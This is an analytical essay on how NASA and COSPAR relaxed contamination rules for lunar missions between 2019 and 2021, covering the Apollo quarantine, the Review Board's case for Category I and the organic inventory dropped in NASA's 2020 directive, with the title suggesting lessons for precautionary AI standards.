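# The relaxation of contamination rules for the Moon, and what it suggests for precautionary AI standards

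## What contamination rules for the Moon protect, and what they required by 2019

Planetary protection is the set of rules that limit contamination of other worlds by material from Earth, and of Earth by material from other worlds. Forward contamination occurs when a spacecraft carries microbes or organic (carbon-based) material to another world, so that scientists who later look there for life, or for the chemistry that comes before life, can no longer tell what was native. Back contamination occurs when a spacecraft brings something harmful back to Earth. Rules against both date from the first years of spaceflight, before anyone had seen either harm happen.

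Contamination rules for the Moon required sterilisation and quarantine in the 1960s, nothing in the following decades, and a modest amount of paperwork from 2008. Between 2019 and 2021, NASA and COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, reduced that paperwork as NASA's Artemis programme and several companies were preparing to land. Many proposed safety rules for advanced AI also address harms that have not happened yet, so the lunar case offers limited evidence of how such rules hold up when money and prestige favour relaxing them.

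### Who writes the rules

COSPAR is a non-governmental scientific body whose Panel on Planetary Protection drafts the policy that spacefaring states follow. COSPAR fills the panel with roughly equal numbers of space-agency representatives and independent scientists. The policy must rest on current peer-reviewed science, so its requirements can change as new results come in.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", and to adopt appropriate measures where necessary. COSPAR's policy guides states in meeting that obligation, but COSPAR (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and not legally binding. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space.

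NASA turns the COSPAR policy into requirements for its own missions. Going into 2019, those requirements were in NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2017), which covered only robotic missions and was due to expire on 1 June 2019. NASA's planetary protection officer assigned each mission a category. NASA also refused hardware, data or funding to outside missions unless their operators followed rules broadly consistent with COSPAR's. This gave it some influence over partners, but little over an American company that sought none of these. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported in *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (2020) that it was still uncertain how the government would supervise such a company.

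The categories run from I to V and apply to individual missions, so an orbiter and a lander bound for the same planet can fall into different categories. The table follows COSPAR (2020), the last edition of the policy before the lunar rules changed in 2021.

| Category | Missions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for chemical evolution or the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | None |
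| II | Any mission to a body of significant interest where contamination has only a remote chance of spoiling later research, such as Venus, comets or the Moon | Short documents; for the Moon, an organic inventory too |
| III | Mostly flybys and orbiters, at bodies where that chance is significant, such as Mars or Europa | Fuller documents, clean-room assembly, a trajectory that avoids accidental impact, possibly a reduction in microbes aboard |
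| IV | Mostly landers and probes, at the same bodies | Counts of microbes aboard, an organic inventory, more control procedures, possibly partial sterilisation |
| V | Any mission that returns to Earth | For the Moon and Venus, nothing beyond the outbound duties; for Mars and Europa, strict containment of samples and exposed hardware |

COSPAR defined "remote" in Category II narrowly, by whether organisms from Earth could survive and replicate at the destination or reach somewhere they could. The Moon easily fits Category II on that test because nothing from Earth will grow there. Since 2008, though, the concern about the Moon has been chemical contamination, and molecules can interfere with later measurements without reproducing. The 2026 edition broadens the definition of a "significant" chance to include places where contamination would compromise evidence of chemical evolution, but still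 leaves the Moon in Category II.

### From quarantine to no duties at all

The early lunar rules were strict because so little was known. Seasly and Benardini, two NASA officials, trace them to a December 1960 memo on decontaminating and sterilising lunar spacecraft in their 2024 presentation, *Evolving, Enabling and Ensuring Safety of Terrestrial, Orbital and Planetary Environments*. In September 1963, NASA replaced full sterilisation with clean-room assembly, with spore-killing agents where appropriate.

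Back contamination got more attention as the crewed landings approached. Most scientists doubted that there was life on the Moon at any depth, according to Prologue Magazine, the periodical of the US National Archives. But a July 1964 conference convened by the Academies' Space Science Board concluded that no one could rule it out, and recommended at least three weeks of strict quarantine for returning astronauts. The following year, NASA's Houston centre argued that material near the lunar surface was surely sterile. The Public Health Service rejected the argument, and its representative said that an effective quarantine would be worth having even if it cost $50 million.

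NASA's quarantine was leakier than that exchange suggests. The strictest contamination rule the Moon has ever had was already giving way to engineering convenience in its first year of use. The National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory* records that the returning command module vented its air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet. The Houston centre bypassed the objection to venting because it judged a filter, which would have weighed 30 pounds, too heavy. After Apollo 12, a cut glove in the laboratory sent 11 exposed people into quarantine, while some others fled the area before the guards arrived.

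In early 1970, after reviewing the results of the first two landings, the interagency committee in charge of the quarantine recommended ending it for crews, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history reproduced by Apollo Explorer. The Space Science Board agreed in general but wanted to keep it for Apollo 13, which was heading for highland terrain unlike the plains the first two crews had sampled. An explosion aboard prevented that landing. NASA then kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because its crew would bring back a deep core that might differ from surface soil. When those samples also showed nothing alarming, NASA revoked the requirement in the spring of 1971.

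Scientists concluded from the Apollo samples that the Moon is sterile. They still valued it as a record of how solar system materials evolved, but no longer thought it mattered to biology. COSPAR placed lunar missions in Category I in 1983, and for the next quarter century those missions had no planetary protection requirements for the outbound or return trip.

### Polar ice and the 2008 tightening

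The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, so the Sun never rises far above the horizon at the poles, and the floors of some craters get no sunlight. Some of these permanently shadowed regions have been dark for two billion years or more, and the coldest stay below 50 kelvin (about −223 °C). At these temperatures, water, ammonia, carbon dioxide and other volatiles (substances that evaporate easily) freeze and can last for billions of years if nothing disturbs them. Researchers proposed as early as 1952 that ice might collect there, and in 1998 neutron measurements from the Lunar Prospector orbiter gave evidence that it had.

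Planetary protection concerns what froze along with the Moon's ice, rather than the ice's usefulness to astronauts. Comets and carbon-rich meteorites delivered water and organic compounds to the early Earth and Moon, and some of those compounds may have supplied the ingredients for prebiotic chemistry, the reactions that preceded life. Geological processes have erased that record on Earth. The National Academies' *Study of the History of the Solar System and Its Prebiotic Chemistry*, a chapter of the 2020 report, explains that the lunar cold traps may have preserved a record of the compounds available when life began. The traps might also contain evidence of organic compounds forming there, since radiation can drive such reactions down to about a metre below the surface. The ratio of heavy to ordinary hydrogen in the ice could help determine whether Earth's water came from comets or asteroids.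 Comets and the icy moons of the outer planets may hold similar information, but the Moon is much easier to reach.

Such a record is easy to contaminate. Chemists found amino acids in the Apollo soils at between 0.2 and 42.7 parts per billion, and the carbon isotopes in one of them, glycine, pointed mainly to contamination from Earth. Other amino acids in the same soils, of kinds not found in proteins, may have come from meteorites or comets. Separating native material from contamination took careful isotope work, even in samples from outside the polar regions.

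In 2004, COSPAR's panel considered whether to give the shadowed regions limited protection by making record-keeping compulsory. In 2008, COSPAR moved the Moon from Category I to Category II and added a requirement for an organic inventory. NASA's outside advisers endorsed the change that November because the cold traps "may contain a record" of volatile material from the solar system's evolution (Atlas, 2008, *Planetary Protection Subcommittee meeting, November 2008*). They said that possible contamination of that record by human activity deserved documentation, but did not recommend preventing it.

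The evidence behind the 2008 decision was suggestive and mostly gathered remotely. Better evidence came the next year, when NASA's LCROSS mission deliberately caused an impact in Cabeus, a shadowed crater near the south pole. Instruments detected water in the debris, along with ammonia, sulphur compounds and simple organics such as methanol and methane. These findings strengthened the case for the rule. The impact also showed how little the rule forbade, since a mission could strike the same ground that had prompted the tightening.

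### What a mission owed in 2019

A robotic NASA mission to the Moon owed four short documents under the 2017 directive:

- a planetary protection plan naming the intended or potential impact sites;
- a brief report at least 90 days before launch;
- another within 60 days after launch, giving the actual trajectory;
- an end-of-mission report, due within 60 days, stating where the hardware had ended up.

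The plan could omit the management and facilities sections required for missions in higher categories. A formal review took place only if the planetary protection officer asked for one.

Missions also had to provide an organic inventory, a list of every organic material aboard with a total mass above 1 kg. In COSPAR's wording, a complete inventory also covered organic products that the propulsion and life-support systems might release, with the main chemical constituents described and measured. The inventory was meant to let a chemist who found an odd compound in polar ice decades later check whether a lander had brought it. The requirement was easy to miss in NASA's directive. The general list of Category II documents does not mention an inventory. It appears in a separate list of target bodies, headed "advisory only", as "Moon (with organic inventory)". A project manager would presumably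 have learned of it from the letter assigning the mission its category, which could add other conditions.

A lander could take any quantity of plastic, lubricant or paint to any part of the Moon, including the shadowed craters, as long as its operator recorded the materials. Operators did not have to sterilise the spacecraft or count the microbes on it. By comparison, a Category IV Mars lander could carry at most 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, even if it had no instruments for detecting life.

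The lunar rule was already light before anyone relaxed it, and its most recent change had tightened it. This limited the harm or savings that any later loosening could bring. Lunar missions in 2019 did not have to do expensive sterilisation, so COSPAR and NASA could relax the rule only by requiring less information.

The rule also required the same inventory for orbiters, equatorial landers and polar landers, although the scientific reason for it concerned the poles. Seasly and Benardini calculate that the polar zones COSPAR singled out in 2021, when it split lunar landings into Categories IIa and IIb, make up about 1% of the lunar surface. There was a reasonable case for requiring less of missions elsewhere, but exhaust from a distant landing may also reach the polar cold traps.

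### Erosion and justified correction

An anticipatory rule guards against a harm that has not yet been observed. The Apollo quarantine was one, and the lunar inventory is another. Such rules are hard to evaluate because, when nothing goes wrong, the rule may have worked or may never have been needed.

Erosion is a loosening of a rule's duties, scope or enforcement that new evidence about the hazard does not justify, whatever the motive. Astronauts and lunar scientists disliked the quarantine and its end suited them, but by then three crews had returned from the surface without infection and tests on the samples had found nothing harmful. NASA also kept the rule for the two missions whose samples might have been different. This is roughly what a justified correction looks like, because the evidence came first and the rule was loosened only as far as the evidence supported. The unfiltered vent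 on the command module fits the definition of erosion much better, because the reason for omitting a filter was its weight.

Seasly and Benardini set out a similar order for future changes to NASA's policy. New science comes first, then consensus among scientists through peer review and workshops, and only then the drafting of policy and an assessment of its effects on engineering and planned missions. Benardini was NASA's planetary protection officer at the time, and the two were drawing lessons from the lunar changes after NASA had made them, so their order is better read as a standard to aim for than as a description of what NASA had done.

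The relevant evidence for the lunar inventory would cover what spacecraft release, how much of it reaches the shadowed regions, and how much would spoil a measurement there. In late 2020 the Academies' committee found that studies of these questions were lacking, according to the conference abstract of *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (2021). *Scientific context for reviewing planetary protection protocols for lunar exploration* (Anand, Batty and colleagues, 2025) reports that a European Science Foundation working group set up to review the lunar rules concluded that no one can yet assess whether contamination compromises the shadowed regions' value for studying prebiotic chemistry.

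A rule may deserve to be dropped for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Perhaps the inventories are more trouble than they are worth, or nobody reads them. Under the definition, dropping even a useless rule without new evidence about the hazard counts as erosion, so the label describes what happened to the protection, not whether the change was wise.

A lack of reported contamination should carry little weight as evidence that the hazard is small. Contamination of polar ice would be discovered only when someone analysed the ice, and exploration of the sites most likely to hold ice has barely begun. No spacecraft had landed around Shackleton Crater, beside the south pole, by August 2026, when *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 moon mission until 2027* (Kovac, 2026) reported that China had postponed its probe to search for ice there until at least 2027.

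## The 2019 Independent Review Board and its case for lighter lunar rules

The push to relax the lunar rule grew out of a wider argument about Mars and private spaceflight, in which the Moon was a minor topic. The Planetary Protection Independent Review Board, which NASA chartered in 2019, made only one recommendation about lunar categories and supported it with a paragraph of reasoning. The Board thought most of the Moon had no bearing on the origin of life, and recommended that NASA study how much of it could be exempted from the Category II paperwork. The National Academies reviewed the Board's work the following spring and found little evidence behind much of it, but they agreed with more of its position on the Moon than their criticisms might suggest.

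### How the Board came about

In February 2016, NASA's Science Mission Directorate asked the National Academies to examine how planetary protection policy is made. A committee under Joseph Alexander reported in mid-2018. The Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020) recounts that the committee examined the policy process but not the content of individual requirements. The committee urged NASA to consider companies' views when making policy. It also found that no federal agency had clear authority over what a private spacecraft did after launch, and that only missions to places that might support life, such as Mars, Europa and Enceladus, needed substantial precautions. Its report said little about lunar rules, and when a reporter asked Alexander about the study that November, he called the requirements for places like the Moon and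 asteroids "very straightforward and simple".

The 2018 committee also backed NASA's move, already under way, of the Office of Planetary Protection from the science directorate to the agency's safety organisation. The Office had been in the science directorate for decades, so the official who settled its disputes with a mission was also responsible for that mission. The committee called this an inherent conflict of interest. The move gave the Office formal procedures for resolving such disputes. The Office still wrote policy, implemented it and checked compliance, which *New Approach to Planetary Protection Needed as More Players Engage in Exploration* (2018) described as "several conflicting duties", but it was now more independent of the missions it supervised. The Review Board, by contrast, would report to the head of the science directorate.

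Industry supplied much of the pressure for a review. In November 2018, NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, set up a Regulatory and Policy Committee within the NASA Advisory Council, the agency's panel of outside advisers. As a congressman, Bridenstine had co-sponsored a bill to stop COSPAR's guidelines from counting as international obligations of the United States. The new committee had representatives from 11 companies, along with a policy scholar, a law professor and one scientist, according to *New Committee Brings Industry Viewpoint to NAC, Seeks Changes to Planetary Protection* (2018), a report on the news site SpacePolicyOnline. At its first meeting, members adopted several pre-drafted texts with little debate. In one, they asked NASA to include industry in a team that would write new US contamination policy. The chair, Mike Gold of the satellite company Maxar, said industry basically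 wanted to be included.

The full Advisory Council took up the proposal in December. It called for a task force from industry, science and government, and warned that adopting COSPAR's guidelines without revising them would have "a chilling effect" on robotic, human and private missions. Thomas Zurbuchen, the head of the science directorate, agreed to create one. *NASA to Form Task Force to Review Planetary Protection Guidelines* (2018) describes a plan to send the task force's proposals to the Advisory Council, then to the Academies, and finally to COSPAR for international agreement. Scientists outside NASA would therefore have had two chances to object before the international guidelines changed.

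### A three-month review

NASA announced the Board on 23 April 2019 to carry out a quick, independent review of COSPAR's contamination guidelines in light of four developments: plans to bring samples back from Mars, private robotic missions, eventual human missions to Mars, and exploration of the outer planets' icy moons. The list covered the Moon only through private companies' plans to go there.

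The Board worked from late June to late September, meeting four times in person and holding 11 teleconferences. Under the review outline, each member would work an estimated three to four hours a week, plus possible travel. In the final report, which NASA (2019) published that October, members acknowledged that their time and resources allowed them to evaluate the subject only "at a top level."

Alan Stern, a planetary scientist at the Southwest Research Institute and a former head of NASA's science directorate, chaired the Board. Four of the other ten members came from industry:

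- Edward Bierhaus of Lockheed Martin;
- Erika Wagner of Blue Origin;
- Paul Wooster of SpaceX;
- Tommy Sanford of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, a trade association.

The remaining six worked at universities, research institutes and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds many of NASA's planetary spacecraft. NASA recruited all of them. The charter allowed a report without consensus, but nobody dissented.

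The agendas of the in-person meetings suggest that the Board heard a lot about Mars and Europa but little about the Moon. Only one session title mentions a lunar venture. In that session, a NASA official discussed experience with Moon Express, a company that planned to land on the Moon, and Red Dragon, SpaceX's proposed Mars lander. No title mentions polar ice or the organic inventory. Other speakers joined by teleconference, and the Moon may have come up in general briefings, but these sessions were a weak basis for a recommendation about lunar categories.

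### The argument for Category I

The Board made 34 findings and 43 recommendations. Its reasoning about the Moon went as follows:

1. The Moon was in Category II because of its supposed interest for chemical evolution and the origin of life.
2. In general, though, scientists are not interested in the Moon for what it can reveal about the origin of life or its building blocks.
3. Places near the poles where ice is known to exist are an exception, and these "could remain Category II".
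4. Most other places on and inside the Moon are not relevant to how life began, so NASA should study how much of the Moon could be Category I.

The Board added that having different categories for different places could make exploration much simpler for both government and private missions. This fit its general view that contamination rules should become more specific as knowledge improves. The rules might vary with location, depth, the number of earlier missions to a world, and how well organisms from Earth could survive there.

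Much of this is reasonable because the scientific case for the inventory concerned the poles. The Board also asked for a study rather than an immediate change.

However, the argument has a gap between its last two steps. Even if the ground under a lander has no scientific value for the origin of life, the lander's exhaust may travel to ground that does. The Board asked NASA to analyse how contamination moves around Mars and the icy moons before relaxing the rules there, but for the Moon it asked only how much of the surface and subsurface could change category.

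The Board's definition of forward contamination may help explain the omission. Its glossary defined the term as the delivery of "terrestrial biology" to other worlds, while COSPAR's policy, which the Board reprinted in an appendix, also covers organic contamination. Nothing from Earth will grow on the Moon, so under the Board's narrower definition a lunar rule would have very little to prevent, and an inventory of plastics and propellants would have no obvious purpose. The definition may have been careless, since the Board mentioned organic material in its background section and referred to chemical evolution in its lunar argument. But the definition left out the concern that had led COSPAR to require the inventory.

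### Private missions and NASA's leverage

The Board wanted planetary protection policy to recognise encouraging private missions as a NASA and national objective, alongside science and exploration. It cited the law that created NASA, which as amended requires the agency to encourage the fullest commercial use of space, and the 2010 National Space Policy, which directed federal agencies to minimise the regulatory burden on commercial space activities. It said government supervision should be transparent, timely and predictable, and should keep companies' costs down where possible.

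These are legitimate aims for a government, but they are not evidence about the hazard. They would apply just as well if a single landing could ruin every deposit of polar ice. Relaxing the rules for these reasons alone would count as erosion.

The Board's position on enforcement was more mixed. NASA is not a regulator, but the Board found that it could probably influence American companies by making compliance a condition of "current or future NASA business or NASA support". The reference to future business would have given NASA some leverage over a company that needed no help with its current flight but might want a contract later. *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines* (2019) notes that private missions may depend on NASA's tracking stations or other services, so many companies would need the agency anyway.

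The Board urged caution about using this leverage. It warned that too much pressure could make NASA miss opportunities to work with private missions, and said officials above the Office of Planetary Protection should carefully review any policy on the matter. In the briefing slides *NASA Planetary Protection Independent Review Board (PPIRB) & Report*, Stern stated the finding more firmly, as something NASA "can" do, and left out the warning.

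The Board also recommended that the government choose an agency to regulate private missions in which NASA has no significant involvement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and may ask NASA for advice on contamination, but it can apparently reject that advice. For breaches such as the undeclared tardigrades aboard the Beresheet lander, the Board preferred penalizing whoever was responsible rather than adding checks for everyone. It did not specify which legal requirements those penalties would enforce, a question the National Academies later raised.

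The Board also wrote that following COSPAR's guidelines was only one way to comply with the Outer Space Treaty, and that other, possibly more appropriate, mechanisms existed. When the National Academies asked which mechanisms it had in mind, Stern named the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. But that committee had endorsed COSPAR in 2017 as the appropriate authority for contamination guidelines. The National Academies also pointed out that intergovernmental bodies typically give companies no direct part in their meetings, so the switch would have worked against the Board's wish for more private participation.

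### What the Academies found

On 16 August 2019, while the Board was still working, Zurbuchen had asked the Academies to review whether the Board's conclusions were consistent with their 2018 report. This was a narrow question, since comparing the conclusions with that report would not show whether they were right.

The National Academies judged 45 of the Board's 77 findings and recommendations consistent with the 2018 report and seven inconsistent. The other 25 covered matters that the earlier report had not discussed. The lunar recommendation was among these 25, so the committee had to assess it largely on its merits.

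The National Academies committee's main general complaint was that the Board had not shown its reasoning. By the committee's count, 52 of the Board's 77 items came without supporting evidence, information or explanation, and only five cited any references. The committee acknowledged that the Board had gathered a wide range of expert input in very little time, and NASA had set the deadline. Unlike most of the items, the lunar recommendation came with a paragraph of explanation, but it cited no research, so a reader who doubted that most of the Moon was irrelevant to the origin of life had no source to check.

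The committee also corrected the Board for assigning categories to parts of the Moon rather than to missions. COSPAR's own text is loose about this, referring to solar system bodies "classified as Category II". But the distinction matters in practice because a map of exempt areas accounts only for where a spacecraft lands, whereas an official categorising a mission can also consider what the spacecraft will release and where that material might go. The committee did not object to treating different parts of the Moon differently, and expected that some lunar missions could face lighter requirements as knowledge improved.

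It gave less support to the premise that most of the Moon has nothing to do with life's origin. The lunar surface preserves a record of impacts over the last four billion years or more, much of which has disappeared from Earth. That record could help scientists understand how life arose after the early bombardment. This is a fair objection to the Board's wording, but a weak reason to keep requiring an inventory of organic materials from equatorial landers, because a few kilograms of plastic and fuel residue will not erase the impact record. The polar ice is a much better reason to keep the inventory, and the Board had already suggested leaving the known ice deposits in Category II.

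### How much did compliance cost?

The practical case for Category I depended on how much work it would save. The National Academies thought the difference between Categories I and II "would appear to be minimal for any experienced space hardware developer". Even a student team building a CubeSat, a miniature satellite made from standard cube-shaped units, would already have an equipment list and a simple project plan that met or nearly met the Category II requirements.

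CubeSats faced a stricter inventory threshold, 10 g instead of the usual 1 kg. J. Andy Spry told the committee that NASA was using this figure for 13 CubeSats due to fly as secondary payloads on Artemis I, so that it could calculate totals for the whole launch. If each of the 13 carried just under 1 kg of the same plastic, a 1 kg threshold would leave almost 13 kg unrecorded. A 10 g threshold would limit the unrecorded amount to at most 130 g.

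Under the stricter threshold, some of the smallest teams had to keep the most detailed records. To reduce the work, the Office developed a one-page inventory template. The committee did not find the lunar requirement onerous "at first blush", but it wanted a more rigorous scientific evaluation of what the CubeSat threshold should be.

Trajectory analysis was a more plausible source of expense. Lisa Pratt, NASA's planetary protection officer, told the committee that small companies and university teams could struggle to show, with a given statistical confidence, that their spacecraft would not accidentally hit a body such as Mars. Her testimony deserves some weight because she ran the office that enforced the rules. But hitting Mars is much less of a concern for a lander bound for the Moon than for spacecraft that travel beyond the Earth and Moon.

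Stern told the committee that the Board had "sensed" that there might be a minimum cost of compliance even for the smallest and simplest spacecraft. The committee could not verify this in the time it had. It suggested that the Office study whether this minimum existed and how large it was, perhaps using Commercial Lunar Payload Services, the programme through which NASA pays companies to carry its instruments to the Moon. It also suggested that NASA could help small teams with their trajectory calculations, which would have reduced their costs without removing any protection.

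The Board had evidence that planetary protection could be expensive, but very little of it came from lunar missions. Its clearest example was the requirement that Europa Clipper, a mission to one of Jupiter's moons, deliver less than one living organism to Europa's liquid water. The Board also complained that NASA had added requirements late in some projects, including through categorisation letters. The 2018 committee had found much the same problem, with the Office issuing requirements informally by letter, email and word of mouth. Lunar teams may have faced this too, given how easy the inventory was to miss in NASA's directive. A clearer directive would have solved that problem, and the Board separately recommended one.

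The Board's finding about cheap spacecraft also gives only limited support to its lunar recommendation. It warned that compliance would take up a larger share of a small mission's budget, "particularly for those missions beyond PP Category II". Lunar missions were in Category II, so by the Board's account they were not the worst affected.

Neither the Board nor the Academies estimated how many hours or dollars the lunar paperwork took. The Academies had the better argument because they cited specific documents and showed how short they were, but they too were reasoning from the text of the rules. Since the requirements were so light, I think it was up to those who considered them a burden to prove it, and the Board did not do so.

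### What the Academies conceded

The Academies made their largest concession on Artemis. A long-term human presence on the Moon would involve crews, heavy machinery and perhaps mining, and the committee thought this would make an inventory of all organic materials above 1 kg "essentially impossible". It accepted that this difficulty would justify Category I requirements for landings in regions of interest, provided that scientists had already explored those regions and evaluated their scientific value.

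The two halves of that position rest on different grounds. The difficulty of keeping an inventory has no bearing on whether contamination would do harm, and a crewed base would probably release far more organic material than the robotic landers that could keep one. Relaxing the rules on that ground alone would excuse the largest sources of contamination because they were large. The proviso about prior exploration ties the concession to evidence. If scientists had already studied a site and found nothing there that contamination could spoil, lighter duties would be a justified correction, at least for material that stayed at the site.

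The committee therefore agreed with the Board that NASA and lunar scientists should study whether some landings could fall into Category I. It proposed that an expert group review the data from Apollo and later missions to decide which regions scientists knew well enough. The Board had said only that places with polar ice "could" remain in Category II, but the committee wrote that any mission touching the ice should stay in at least that category until scientists knew the ice's chemical composition and had assessed what it meant for astrobiology.

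NASA had begun acting on the Board's report well before this advice arrived. In his cover letter of October 2019, Zurbuchen called the report a first step and said he had asked Pratt and Lori Glaze, the head of NASA's planetary science division, to lead the work of implementing its findings and recommendations. The Academies published their assessment in April 2020, requesting one study of lunar categories and another of compliance costs. NASA issued its lunar directive on 9 July, less than three months later.

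## NASA's July 2020 directive for lunar missions

On 9 July 2020, NASA issued interim directive 8715.128, a temporary change to its standing rules that exempted missions to about 99% of the Moon's surface from planetary protection duties. Missions to the poles and to historic landing sites still had to report on what they carried, but NASA also changed what went into those reports, which is harder to defend than the exemption.

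### The two lunar categories

The lunar directive replaced the single Category II for Moon missions with two categories, which the National Academies described in their review of the science later that year. Category I-L covered places of no direct interest for understanding chemical evolution, and places where contamination from Earth would not jeopardise exploration. Missions there had no planetary protection requirements. Category II-L covered places of significant interest for chemical evolution where biological contamination had only a remote chance of compromising later research. It applied south of 79°S, north of 86°N, and at the Apollo landing sites and other historic sites.

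NASA set the latitude limits to cover the permanently shadowed regions, but some of these regions lie closer to the equator than those limits. *NASA Planetary Protection Update* (Benardini, 2021), which includes NASA's own history of the lunar rules, links the 2008 tightening to ice deposits anywhere poleward of 70° in either hemisphere. The area poleward of 70° is about 6% of the Moon's surface, whereas the directive's two polar caps make up about 1%, nearly nine-tenths of it in the south. A lander bound for a shadowed crater at 75°S would therefore have faced no requirements under the directive.

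The historic sites were a new kind of entry, and the National Academies noted that including them departed from planetary protection's traditional focus on contamination. But NASA had a scientific reason. Main Engine Cut Off's *NASA Updates Planetary Protection Policies, Downgrades Most of the Moon* (2020) says the main purpose was to protect biological material left by the Apollo crews. *Updates to NASA Planetary Protection Policies for Robotic and Crewed Missions* (2020), which an industry group published on Explore Deep Space, likewise explains that the sites were valuable for studying what the astronauts left.

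Category II-L missions had to provide an inventory of the living and dead biological materials in their hardware and payloads. Crewed missions also had to list how much biological waste would stay on the Moon and what would happen to it. In this respect the directive went further than the 2017 rules, which covered only robotic missions.

The directive was due to expire after one year, on 9 July 2021, unless NASA extended it. NASA formally cancelled it that September and returned to COSPAR's categories. In the directive, NASA had acknowledged "incomplete knowledge of transport mechanisms on the lunar surface" and stated that the categories could change with new information. This was a large concession, since the exemption depended on exhaust from distant landings doing no harm at the poles. The planetary scientist Carlé Pieters quoted the caveat to an Academies committee in *Planetary Protection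 Categorization of Lunar Missions* (2020).

### Which missions it covered

The directive applied to missions NASA controlled, commercial missions it sponsored and joint missions it took part in. If NASA only supported someone else's mission, the rules applied as far as the contract or agreement specified. The rules covered orbiters as well as landers. An American company flying to the lunar south pole without NASA funding or other support had no duties under the directive.

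This was mostly an old gap, but the National Academies pointed out that the lunar directive also lacked a reminder that NASA had included in the companion directive on Mars. *Biological Planetary Protection for Human Missions to Mars* (2020) recognises that the Outer Space Treaty places legal requirements on non-governmental entities as well as on the government. The omission did not change anyone's treaty obligations, but it made the lunar directive less useful to a company wondering whether the rules applied to it.

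The Mars directive, 8715.129, set no numerical limits on contamination from crews. It committed NASA to research on monitoring microbes, containing waste and understanding how Martian conditions might spread or kill organisms from Earth. It was originally due to last three years, and *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) listed it as cancelled by January 2026.

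NASA hoped the two directives would influence missions beyond its control. Mike Gold, who had chaired the 2018 industry committee, was now NASA's acting head of international and interagency relations. He said at a Moon Dialogs event that the directives would be a path forward for other countries and private companies, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Issues Interim Modernized Planetary Protection Guidelines*. The space lawyer Tanja Masson-Zwaan suggested there that states could make planetary protection a condition of a company's licence. Moon Dialogs' *Planetary Protection and Lunar Activities* (2020), a report on the event, still listed the treatment of private missions as an open question.

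### Why count biological material?

The definition of Category II-L did not match the requirement it placed on missions. Polar ground qualified because of its interest for the study of chemical evolution, but the definition considered only the risk from *biological* contamination, and missions had to list only biological material. The Review Board's glossary had also limited forward contamination to biological contamination, but it is unclear whether NASA took the wording from there.

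The National Academies confirmed that the directive no longer required an organic inventory from any mission landing on the Moon. NASA's earlier inventory form, which the National Academies reprinted in its September 2019 version as *NASA Organic Inventory Template* (2020), had a section for adhesive tapes and another headed "Other". The second covered thread, nylon, Velcro, two hydrazine-based rocket fuels and "payload biological materials (living or dead)". Under the directive, Category II-L missions still had to list roughly the last of these items.

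Their committee divided possible contamination into three kinds and ranked them by how much they should worry a lunar scientist:

- Organisms were the least concerning.
- Solid organics such as plastics would break down slowly and release their products only near the spacecraft.
- Gases from rocket engines, and from the vents of crewed landers and habitats, were the most likely to confuse studies of the polar ice.

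NASA had therefore dropped the inventory for the most worrying kind but kept it for the least worrying. The National Academies committee went further and called inventories of biological materials "unimportant" for planetary protection on the Moon. It reasoned that nothing lives or multiplies on the lunar surface, natural processes would not carry biological contamination below it, and scientists could compare any biological material in a sample with organisms from Earth.

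The biological inventory still has some value. Dead cells and human waste contain organic molecules, including the amino acids that chemists had trouble tracing in the Apollo soils. A crewed base could leave a lot of waste, and a record of it would help anyone analysing nearby ground. Biological material was also the obvious thing to record at the Apollo sites, where the scientific interest lay in what the crews had left behind. But NASA applied the same duty to the poles, where it was much less suitable. A robotic lander carries very little biological material, but its engine releases gas over the ground it was sent to study.

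The old organic inventory had its own flaws. It left out most of the gas in rocket exhaust, which is not organic. The National Academies warned that such gases could still matter for studies of prebiotic chemistry. A list of a lander's plastics, on the other hand, would be of little use in judging its effect on a distant crater. COSPAR representatives told the committee that there might be a case for limiting the inventory to the volatile products of propulsion and life support, which would have made the paperwork shorter and more relevant. NASA also shortened the paperwork, but it dropped the information on those volatiles along with the rest.

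NASA had reason to know before its July 2020 directive that researchers were worried about contamination. That spring, COSPAR's planetary protection panel surveyed lunar researchers and others involved in exploration about contamination of polar volatiles. NASA's Lunar Exploration Analysis Group collected about 40 American responses and submitted them in a document dated 8 May. Ninety experts from other countries also took part. Respondents were strongly concerned that contamination could compromise future research. A majority supported some combination of measuring what propellants release, keeping inventories of organic materials and setting aside protected areas. The options the National Academies listed did not include an inventory of microbes.

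Even NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, described a broader requirement than the one he was announcing. Gohd (2020), in *NASA unveils new rules to protect the moon and Mars*, quotes him saying that NASA had to inventory "every kind of biological substance and even nonbiological substance", with organics as his example. That rule would have made sense for the poles. The biological inventory NASA adopted was a fairly basic flaw because it did not address the reason for protecting the ice.

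### The 2024 landing and the public case for change

NASA was working to a tight schedule. Business Insider's *How NASA plans to protect the Moon from Earth's germs* gave 2024 as the date of the crewed Artemis mission to which the new duties would apply. ASU News' *How do we keep the moon unspoiled?* (2020) reported that Bridenstine told the online audience at the launch, "We're moving very, very rapidly." He also said that legal structures help develop space by providing certainty, and that NASA did not want to create uncertainty.

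His main justification was that NASA was trying to balance the interests of scientists, human explorers and companies. Zurbuchen, NASA's science chief, said in the announcement, which SpaceNews carried, that NASA was enabling sustainable exploration of the Moon while safeguarding future science in the permanently shadowed regions, which had "immense scientific value". Stern, the Review Board's chair, said at the launch event that making Category I the default for the Moon was a good example of the flexibility that policy needed.

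These were reasons for wanting simpler rules, but in the published accounts of the directive's release, neither Bridenstine nor Zurbuchen cited a new finding about how contamination behaves on the Moon or named a lunar mission that the old paperwork had held up. NASA said its earlier policies would in effect have prohibited human exploration of Mars, and strict limits on microbes are hard to meet with a crew aboard. The lunar paperwork had no such effect, so SpacePolicyOnline's report that international rules were too strict for many planned activities fits Mars much better than the Moon.

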